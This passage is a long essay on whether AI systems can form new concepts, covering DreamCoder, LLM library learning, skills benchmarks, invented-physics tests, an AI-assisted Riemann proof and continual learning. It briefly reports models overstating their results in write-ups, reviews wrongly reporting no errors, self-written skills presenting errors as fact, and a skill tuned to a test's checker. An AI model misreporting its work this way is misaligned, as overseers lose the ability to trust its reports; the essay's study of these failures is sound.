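Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that Carey's account of counting assumes what it should explain. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the numbers up to nine and understand the first three. Both work out that each word on the list means one more thing than the word before. But Jan has learned to start again after nine, so she calls ten cookies "none" and eleven cookies "one". She follows the rule just as Fran does, yet she has only ten numbers. The rule doesn't settle which word comes next once the memorised words run out. Fran must have learned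 from somewhere else how the list continues, and Rips and colleagues argue that once she knows this, she no longer needs the rule.

Fran presumably got that structure from the English number system, which other people invented. So Carey's cases are better evidence that learners can pick up concepts from their surroundings than that they can create them alone. Carey notes that children get their placeholders from adults, whereas scientists must invent their own. A language model could likewise get an unfamiliar notation from its prompt and learn what the symbols mean by working with them.

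### What a typewriter could type

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes two kinds of hypothesis space. The latent space contains everything a learner could represent, and the explicit space contains only the hypotheses the learner has formulated. Perfors compares the latent space to all the documents a typewriter with unlimited paper could produce, which include *The Tempest* but not an oil painting. The explicit space is like the pages someone has typed, which are the only ones people can read, edit or burn.

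Perfors argues that learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one but can never add anything to the latent space. If some process did add a hypothesis, the rules of that process would define a larger space of everything it could add, and the new hypothesis would have been in that space all along. Only a hypothesis that appeared at random, by no rule, could avoid this. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial", since every possible learner is confined in this sense.

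The philosopher Georges Rey used a similar distinction against Carey. He argued that she had shown how concepts become "manifest", or available for thought, but that children had "possessed" them from the start. Carey replied that this notion of possession is empty because it covers any concept that anyone ever ends up with.

Rule and Piantadosi think people can already express anything a computer could compute, so in theory people have no expressive power left to gain. In practice, memory and time are limited, and a new combination of old concepts can make a large difference to what someone can think. Their example is *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which people try to cross a canal by leaping onto a pole and climbing it as it tips over. Readers who hadn't heard of it have just acquired the concept, although they already knew every word in the description.

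The latent space of a language model that can run any program also includes almost every hypothesis, but the model has to formulate a hypothesis before using it.

### A block worth naming

A new combination of old concepts adds no expressive power, but it can shorten a search. Suppose a searcher writes hypotheses with ten symbols, the digits 0 to 9, and the correct one is 408140814081. There are 10^12 strings of twelve digits, so a searcher that checks a million per second may need almost twelve days.

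But the correct string is the block 4081 written three times. Suppose the searcher learns that 4081 is useful as soon as it tries that block. It finds the block among 10^4 = 10,000 strings and names it B, which becomes an eleventh symbol. The full hypothesis is now BBB, one of 11^3 = 1,331 strings of three symbols. The whole search covers at most 11,331 strings and takes about a hundredth of a second. B doesn't let the searcher express anything new, because it is only shorthand for 4081.

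The signal has to arrive before the searcher has found the full answer, and it has to favour useful blocks over useless ones. For example, a useful block might solve an easier problem by itself or keep turning up in the solutions to earlier problems. Suppose the searcher has already solved three problems, and 4081 appears once in each solution. Defining B as 4081 takes four symbols, but B then replaces four symbols with one in each solution, which removes nine in total. Defining a block that appeared only once would add more symbols than it removed. So a searcher can look for useful blocks by checking which definitions make its past solutions shorter overall.

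Without any signal, the searcher could try every possible block with all 1,331 short strings, about 13 million combinations, which is still far fewer than a trillion. But this reduction depends on a guess that the answer repeats a block of four digits, and the search fails if the guess is wrong. If the definition of B turns out to be useless, it enlarges the search to 11^12 strings of twelve symbols, about three times as many as before.

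### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Logicians have proved that definitions can make this kind of difference. By the pigeonhole principle, eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten. To prove this mechanically, a computer can start with 110 yes-or-no variables, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7", assume that every pigeon has its own hole, and derive a contradiction. A simple method called resolution combines two statements of the form "A or x" and "B or not x" into "A or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof for this problem grows exponentially with the number of holes.

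Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the proof becomes short if the prover may also define new variables. His method removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Suppose eleven pigeons did fit into ten holes, with no two sharing a hole. The method removes pigeon 11 and hole 10, and if another pigeon was in hole 10, it moves that pigeon to the hole pigeon 11 left. Ten pigeons now fit into nine holes. New variables describe where each pigeon is after the move. For example, "pigeon 3 is now in hole 7" means that pigeon 3 was already there, or that it was in hole 10 and pigeon 11 was in hole 7. After nine rounds, two pigeons share one hole, which contradicts the assumption.

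With ten holes, this takes 330 new variables. Each is only an abbreviation, so the prover could in principle replace them all with the original 110. But every definition refers to three variables from the previous round, so writing out a single ninth-round variable takes 3^9 = 19,683 references to the original ones. A prover that can't abbreviate would therefore need an impractically long proof for an argument that otherwise fits in a paragraph.

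Haken's and Cook's results concern how short a proof can be, not how to find one. Cook had to think of the right definition himself, and nothing in the system's rules indicated that it would help.

### Solve, abstract, retrain

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that looks for useful definitions by itself. DreamCoder learns to write short programs from examples. It might see that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T." and have to find a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." It repeats a cycle of three phases:

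- **Solving.** DreamCoder searches for programs that fit the examples, and a neural network tells it which ones to try first.
- **Abstracting.** It rewrites the programs it has found in many equivalent ways and looks for parts that they share. It adds a part to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.
- **Retraining.** It trains the network on the problems it has solved and on new problems that it creates by running random programs from its library.

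Rewriting two programs can reveal a shared idea that isn't visible in their original code. DreamCoder solved "double every number in the list" and "subtract one from every number" with clumsy programs. By rewriting them, it found the operation they shared, "do this to every item in the list", which programmers call *map*. This operation made many harder problems easier to solve.

Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible options at each step. A library shortens the program but adds options, and the network keeps the number of plausible ones low.

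While learning to process lists, DreamCoder first defined an operation that filters a list, then used it to define the maximum, then used that to define the nth largest item. With this last definition, it took under ten minutes to find a sorting program made of five function calls. The same program written in the starting language has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

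DreamCoder also learned text editing from 128 practice problems. Before practice, it solved 3.7 percent of 108 problems from a programming competition within ten minutes each. Afterwards, it solved 79.6 percent. Versions without the library, versions without the network, and versions that stored whole solutions instead of looking for shared parts all did worse across the kinds of problem tested.

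In another experiment, DreamCoder had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, starting with only arithmetic and a few operations on lists. After eight cycles, it had found 93 percent of them. Along the way, it defined the basic operations on vectors. It also defined a general pattern for inverse-square laws, a concept nobody had given it, and used it for both gravity and electric force. The task was much easier than originally discovering the laws, because people had already chosen which quantities to measure and generated the data from the known equations.

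### Do language models reuse what they write?

DreamCoder needs a specially built search and retrains its network in every cycle. A language model with frozen weights could try something similar by writing definitions, saving them and using them later. Closer study showed that several early systems that seemed to succeed at this hardly ever reused what they had saved.

One such system, LEGO-Prover, was meant to prove theorems by building a library of lemmas, small results that help prove larger ones. It produced over 20,000 of them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked the published records of its successful proofs and found that only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. They also examined TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems. Its final libraries held 15 functions, and reusing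 them contributed to a correct answer only three times in 3,201 problems.

LEGO-Prover and TroVE outscored simpler methods mainly because they used more computation. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), LEGO-Prover running on GPT-4o proved 29 percent of a set of theorems, compared with 23 percent for a simpler method with the same number of attempts. But each of LEGO-Prover's attempts used about six times as much computation. When both methods used the same amount, LEGO-Prover proved 24 percent and the simpler method 23 percent. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found the same for TroVE in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. TroVE's developers had reported 20 percent for TroVE and 12 percent for plain prompting. When plain prompting had 15 attempts per problem, as TroVE did, it reached 24 percent. TroVE reached 25 percent after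 Sesterhenn and colleagues corrected an error in how it chose its answers.

Language models may still be able to build useful libraries despite these results. The problems may have had too little in common, and for most of what they did share, Python already comes with functions that people had written and the models knew from training.

Newer agents can use "skills", which are folders of instructions and code for a type of task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared skills written by people with skills that the agents wrote for themselves. The table shows how each kind changed the percentage of tasks that an agent completed:

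| Agent | With its own skills | With people's skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills that could have gone into the task, and some skills presented errors as fact. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar gap on financial tasks. Skills prepared by people raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, while the agents' own skills raised it only to 0.371. The largest gains came from skills that contained tested programs for the calculations.

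DreamCoder adds a new definition only after it has solved problems in which that definition would have helped, whereas the agents in the SkillsBench experiment wrote their skills before they attempted the tasks. With no solutions to learn from, the agents were closer to choosing at random what to define.

Self-written skills seem to work better when a system has a way to tell which ones are good. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates, stores and evaluates its own skills. Its average score on the tasks those skills covered rose from 74.9 to 85.2 percent, while skills written by people gave 81.2 percent. Some of this gain may be specific to the tests, since one of the skills recorded the file format the checking software required. *SkillOS* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to manage a collection of skills for another model, whose weights stayed frozen.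 The success rate on one set of tasks was 61.2 percent, against 55.7 percent for the best alternative way of storing experience.

A bad definition can also do lasting damage, because everything built on it will contain the same mistake. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) had models design their own small programming languages for carrying out written instructions on a board. One language performed worse than having no new definitions because it wrongly treated the board as a rectangular grid. None of the languages Gemini 3.1 Pro designed did better than the minimal set of commands it started with, although a language designed by people helped a great deal.

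Models reuse abstractions they acquired in training. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) altered the internal signals of models that were writing code. They could change what a program did and which programming language it was written in, separately or together. When they trained models further on made-up functions in one programming language, the models could also use those functions in others.

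At least some language models have reusable concepts in their weights but are poor at creating new ones at runtime and saving them in a useful form. This fits the view that training supplies most of a model's concepts. But the finding is about particular systems, and the agents that mastered Brainfuck by generating it from Python reused routines they had written themselves.

### Three questions to ask about a new idea

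The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, such as a new opening in chess. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before, as when composers stopped writing music in a key. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

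Transformational creativity sounds like the thing a confined reasoner could never achieve. But whether an idea counts as transformational depends on how one describes the rules. DreamCoder's sorting program uses operations that didn't exist when it started, so it seems to have changed its own language. Yet the 32-call version was always possible in the starting language, so one could also say that DreamCoder only explored. It is more useful to ask three questions that have clearer answers:

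1. Can someone define the idea in terms the system already had?
2. Does the idea shorten the search for solutions?
3. Does it transfer to problems other than the ones that led to it?

If the answer to the first question were no, the idea would be a counterexample to the claim that reasoners only recombine concepts they already have. Carey thinks a child's concept of seven is such a case, but Fodor would disagree. For a system that can run any program, the answer will nearly always be yes, so the other two questions matter more.

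To answer the second question fairly, researchers have to count the compute used to find the idea and compare the system with one that uses the same total compute without the idea. TroVE looked impressive until Sesterhenn and colleagues made this comparison. The third question has to be tested on new problems, because a system that stores 408140814081 as the answer to one problem can solve that problem instantly next time, but the stored answer may be useless for anything else.

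DreamCoder's text-editing library can be defined in its starting language, yet it made searches much faster and helped with competition problems that DreamCoder had never practised. LEGO-Prover's lemmas can also be defined in old terms, but they gave no clear advantage for the same amount of computation and almost never helped with a second theorem. A random string of twelve digits may never have appeared before, but it would not speed up searches or help with new problems.

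Answering these questions doesn't show whether an idea came from the system or from its training data. DreamCoder's developers knew exactly what it had started with, but an idea that a large language model seems to invent may have been in its training data.

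## Have AI systems produced ideas that their training data did not contain?

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a language model can produce an idea that was not in its training text. They can train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery, or give a current model an unsolved problem. So far, the first method has produced only small models with modest abilities. The second can use the strongest models, but skilled people often work alongside them, which makes it harder to tell where an idea came from. With either method, it also matters whether someone can define the new idea in old terms, whether the idea shortens the search for solutions, and whether it transfers to other problems.

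### Models trained on the past

Several researchers have proposed an "Einstein test" for AI. Experts choose a great discovery, such as Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, and collect what scientists knew before it. Developers train a system on that material alone, and the testers give it the problem that scientists faced at the time. The system may ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results if scientists could have obtained them then. The system passes if its solution is equivalent to the historical one or better. The testers must word the problem carefully, because a hint about which facts turned out to matter could reveal much of the answer.

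Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a similar test in early 2026, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. A system would get all knowledge from before 1911 and have to produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Michael Hla trained a small model, with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900 and prompted it with puzzles that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers were partly right, but it tended to explain the puzzles with classical concepts. The partial successes are hard to interpret because a modern AI model judged the answers. The judge was trained on modern physics, so it may have credited vague sentences with correct ideas that a reader in 1900 would not have found in them. If a judge's scores also guide training,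 they can steer a model towards ideas that its old texts never contained.

The language model talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program in Python, which appeared about sixty years later. The prompt included a few example Python functions, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

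The models solved a few problems. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but in 100 attempts the model could easily have made such a small change by luck. The other correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. Models of the same design trained on web text did far better, though the old-text models improved slowly as they grew.

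People have used ciphers of this kind since antiquity, so the decoder is not a new idea. Python was new to the model, but it came from the prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar notation and use it a little, which falls short of inventing a concept.

Keeping text from after the cutoff date out of the training data is also difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because the filter missed some newer material. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train Talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this affected its behaviour.

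Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Current models are much stronger, and there may not be enough text from before 1931 to train one like them. If a model of that size failed the Einstein test, we would therefore learn little about AI in general.

### Leading models in worlds with different physics

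Zhang avoided the shortage of old text by inventing three worlds whose physics differs from ours. He described them in everyday language and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out their laws. In the first world, speed is proportional to force, so a cart moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops the moment they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs in the sky. In the third, Decay World, everything an observer can measure directly shrinks by 1 percent per second, including the swing of a weight on a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup and the speed of a spinning top.

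Each model saw ten or twelve observations and had to propose a set of rules that explained them, without using words such as "inertia" or "energy". It then had to state the rules more precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and review its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, so the model saw its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Each model made five attempts per world:

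| World | Claude found the rules | GPT-5.5 found the rules | Gemini found the rules | Attempts that passed every required stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed proportional to force | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The first two worlds are weak tests of novelty. Many physics students wrongly believe that speed is proportional to force, and teachers have written a great deal about this mistake, so the models' training data probably contained the idea. It certainly contained Aristotle's physics, usually with an explanation of why it is wrong. The models had difficulty setting that explanation aside, and Gemini in particular kept returning to Newton's laws.

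Decay World is less familiar, and a model found its rule in seven of the 15 attempts. This rule is easy to define in old terms, and it replaces a separate explanation for each kind of object with a single number. But the models often failed to apply it to new cases. All 60 of their numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, typically because the model went back to ordinary physics and assumed that energy was what decayed. After 100 seconds in Decay World, a 10-centimetre swing should shrink to 3.7 centimetres. If its energy shrank by 1 percent per second instead, the swing would still measure about 6 centimetres, because the energy depends on the square of the swing's size.

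So a model can state a new law and still reason with the old one. The models were also poor at noticing this. Across the three worlds, at least two-thirds of their reviews of flawed work wrongly reported no earlier error. Each model had only five attempts in each world, so the differences between the models are uncertain.

### Could a language model have had Einstein's idea?

Zhang's models had observations that pointed to the answer. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that some of the greatest discoveries don't start from such observations, and that language models can't make those discoveries.

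Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what follows from known rules, induction is finding a rule that fits many cases, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

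Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein started work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced his first principles either, because deduction starts from principles. According to Zahavy, Einstein found them by imagining what a falling person would feel, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

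Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid the mistake that made Einstein and Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations for two years. But he thinks it could not have come up with the assumptions, because it has no experience of the physical world. He proposes letting AI systems experiment in realistic simulated worlds, where they could, for example, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens inside.

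It doesn't follow from the absence of prediction errors that there was nothing to guide a search. As Zahavy explains, Einstein was guided by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, and theories in which light and other influences travel through fields at a finite speed. A contradiction between two theories can motivate a search without any new data, and Zahavy accepts that a language model could find this one. He is right that finding a contradiction is different from resolving it, but dividing inference into three kinds doesn't settle whether a model would think of the right resolution. That depends on how the model searches and what it tries first.

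Einstein's reliance on physical imagination also doesn't show that there was no other route. Under his principle, a person in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. A language model already has the words to state this, though the idea may still be very hard to think of.

Zhang's results count against the strongest version of Zahavy's claim. Zahavy says that working out a hidden rule from a handful of examples requires an abductive leap, because there are too few examples for statistics. By that standard, Claude and GPT-5.5 made the leap in all ten of their attempts at the first world, even though they had only read about pushing and had never felt a push. But Zahavy thinks such puzzles leave out the physical imagination that Einstein used, and Zhang chose observations that pointed to the rule, whereas Einstein had to decide for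 himself which facts mattered. The errors in Decay World also support a milder version of Zahavy's view, that familiar physics can get in the way of a new theory even after a model has stated the theory correctly.

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so results in pure mathematics can't refute it. But most of the famous problems that AI has solved are in mathematics.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

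A solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data if nobody had found it. In one version of the Einstein test, based on this idea, a system receives all current knowledge and has to produce a new breakthrough. The most famous candidate so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes up to X is off by no more than about √X, apart from factors that grow more slowly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he worked on it with an internal version of Claude from October 6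 to November 16.

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent experts confirmed the next day that it was correct. Some reports repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but he admitted three days later that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026). By November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, so the original length is a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof contains.

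Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. This simpler problem involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate whole numbers in the same way.

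Divisibility can be used in a similar way for whole numbers. If a whole number is divisible by 2^10 and smaller than 1,000, it must be zero, because the smallest positive multiple of 2^10 is 1,024. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has summarised the Riemann proof in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the central ideas is a conflict of this kind between high divisibility and limited size.

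The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for whole numbers. Claude then suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge says that dozens of Claude's other contributions impressed him as much, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

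The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. An earlier attempt suggests that the human's skill mattered. In August 2026, someone asked Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic, it found a new result about the zeta function that extended earlier work by mathematicians. Even then it had help. The resulting paper, which names Claude as its author, says that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. The two attempts are only roughly comparable, because they may have used different versions of Claude.

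Other people's ideas also became available between the two attempts. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on October 6 with an OpenAI announcement about a related technique. So some of what Claude combined probably reached it through Alpöge's prompts rather than its training data.

### Is there a new idea in the proof?

Every concept in the proof can be defined in existing terms, because Lean requires each new definition to use terms that already exist, down to a small set of basic rules. So a proof checked in Lean could never contain a concept, however original, that was new in Fodor's strict sense.

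Mathematicians usually apply a less strict standard. Understanding AI reports that in March 2026 Terence Tao said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to fit the second description better. Rubinstein's summary describes a surprising link between the distribution of primes and several established subjects, including elliptic curves and theta functions. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. However, he is not a mathematician, and he mapped the proof by automatic analysis.

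The mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note in December that explains part of the argument. She uses a "fourth-power criterion", which concerns a certain weighted sum over prime numbers, sampled only at fourth powers such as 16, 81 and 256. If the sum never grows faster than a given limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero in the wrong place would push the sum over the limit. According to MeteoWeb, this part relies only on results published before Alpöge's announcement. The harder part is proving that the sum stays below the limit, and for that Holtz refers to the Lean proof.

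One of the new constructions, the chain of theta lifts, probably shortened the search, since Alpöge and Claude needed only about six weeks once they took that approach. A fair test would give the same model the same computing power without Alpöge's plan, or with the plan but without the chain, and compare how far it gets with this result. The August attempt is the closest comparison available, though it wasn't designed as one.

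There is better evidence that the method transfers. The same proof covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a much larger family of functions. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to another family, the Dedekind zeta functions, for certain number systems. Its Lean proof assumes three outside results. These problems are closely related to the original, so they don't show whether the chain of theta lifts will help in more distant parts of mathematics.

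Mathematicians can say more about whether the proof's ideas are new once they have read it properly. Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked every step. But Lean's check doesn't show which of the thousands of steps contains an important idea, or whether Claude's training data included something like it in an obscure paper.

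Claude probably didn't copy the whole proof from someone else. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on his own proof without AI for almost twelve years and had shared a draft with other mathematicians. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, says the two proofs take completely different approaches.

### The results from OpenAI

Other well-known problems that OpenAI's systems solved in 2026 raise similar questions about credit and novelty. In May, one of the company's models found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zhang points out that in cases like this people supply the question, the theory around it and the standard for a correct answer. The same is true of the Riemann proof. The model produces a new result in such cases, but people decide what is worth looking for.

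In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe the flow of fluids can break down. The agents showed that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed about what people and machines had each contributed. Credit is especially hard to assign because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted closely related results on the same day. They had built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, so mathematicians had already found a promising approach.

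Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written a proof that people can follow. So people can learn that a statement is true well before anyone knows whether its proof contains a new idea.

OpenAI followed this in October by releasing hundreds of mathematical results together. Understanding AI reports 706 results, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports 377. The best-known result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the weaker version, the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to X grows like some power of X smaller than 1, whereas the full hypothesis sets that power at 1/2.

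One of OpenAI's preprints, cited in *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives a power of 7/8. When X is 10^24, that allows an error of about 10^21, again ignoring slower-growing factors. The full hypothesis allows only about 10^12.

Mathematicians have had more time to study this proof, and they found many familiar ideas in it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says people had toyed with many of its ingredients but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. At first glance, he thought the full Riemann proof was doing something completely different.

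The quasi-Riemann paper was 49 pages long, but within a few weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. If half a page is enough for an expert, the discovery probably depended on one or two well-chosen combinations of known ideas. Being short doesn't make the argument trivial, since number theorists had known most of these ideas for years without combining them in this way.

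### Inventing a better training method

Models have an unusual advantage in mathematics because Lean can easily check each step. Most research has no such checker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method in a field where results are harder to check. It asked two models to develop a way of training AI systems that was as good as one people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. The models could run experiments, and they spent thousands of dollars doing so.

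GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, much like the models that overlooked their own mistakes in Zhang's invented worlds.

Unlike in the Riemann case, no expert guided the models towards a promising approach. Their experiments were also slower and more expensive than a check in Lean, so they could try far fewer ideas. Either difference could explain much of the gap between the two outcomes. The percentages measure how well the models' methods worked, not how original they were, since a new idea may fail and adjusting a familiar one can produce a small gain.

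Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores can't show whether they would have come up with it independently. To repeat the original test with the newest models, researchers would need another method too recent to be in the models' training data.

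## What changes when a deployed system keeps notes, runs experiments or updates its weights?

People who spend years on a problem keep learning as they work, but a language model with frozen weights finishes with the same weights it started with. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. Byrnes argues in his 2026 essay on the subject that frozen models can't do this in any serious sense, however much they read or write. If he is right, there is a low limit in practice on what such a model can work out by deliberating, even though in theory it can run any program.

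### Imitating a player as it learns

Byrnes's example is a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. It starts with random weights, and a learning rule keeps adjusting them so that the network predicts future points more accurately. Suppose developers record a million steps of this learning, train a transformer to predict the Q-network's next move, and then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy the Q-network well at any stage of the recording, from beginner to expert. But Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that aren't in the recording.

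Byrnes's reason is that training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can compute and finds the closest match, much as the coin reasoner settled on a fair coin when the source was really alternating. An ideal imitator with Solomonoff's prior would consider every program, including the Q-network with its learning rule, and would end up running that one. The frozen transformer would have to use its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads, to reproduce what millions of weight changes do to the player. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to learn the result of those changes is to make them, though he allows that activations might imitate a few updates, so a model could perhaps match what a person learns in a minute.

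Some researchers have reported that models they trained to imitate other learners learned how to learn, but Byrnes is unconvinced. He argues that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video-game boss may then need only two because they have learned how to beat that boss, without learning anything about how to learn. As a better test, he proposes training the model on a recording that stops while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the model overtakes the teacher.

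A chain of thought does make a difference to Byrnes's argument in simple cases, although he says it makes none. Takanami and Pehlevan's models, for example, kept improving their estimates by writing each one down and reading it back, which keeps the learner's state in the text and lets the weights stay fixed. But their learner had to estimate perhaps a hundred numbers. To imitate a million updates of a network with a million weights this way, a model would have to write a trillion numbers. So the learning process is not strictly outside the model's hypothesis space, but Byrnes is right that the model couldn't realistically carry it out.

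### A textbook for an unknown science

A model might not need to copy a learning algorithm number by number if it could learn from explanations. To test this idea, Byrnes imagines that developers remove everything about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, then put a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that go beyond the book and develop the subject further.

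Byrnes predicts that a model with fixed weights could not learn a new subject such as linear algebra from a textbook and its own notes, because the concepts build on each other. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If a model had 100 layers and needed ten of them to work out each new concept from the earlier ones, for example, a single pass could get through at most ten successive concepts. The model can write notes, but it reads them with the same weights, so Byrnes sees them as extra pages of a book it doesn't understand. A student would need weeks with the same textbook, but her brain would change as she read. If she could send her finished notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, because her brain would not yet have changed.

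Critics reply that writing gets around the limit on layers. A model could work out what a matrix is, write itself a suitable explanation, and use all its layers again to build on that explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that prove useful later. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could make eigenvectors clear to such a model in one pass.

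This answer assumes that a model has to grasp the whole tower in every pass. Often it needs only the next step. For example, it can follow a thousand swaps of cups by writing down their order after each swap. Byrnes accepts that a model could calculate this way, but he doesn't count it as understanding. His worry is more plausible when the model has to decide which step is worth taking, which may be where understanding matters most. In Zhang's Decay World, models stated an unfamiliar law but went back to ordinary physics when they applied it.

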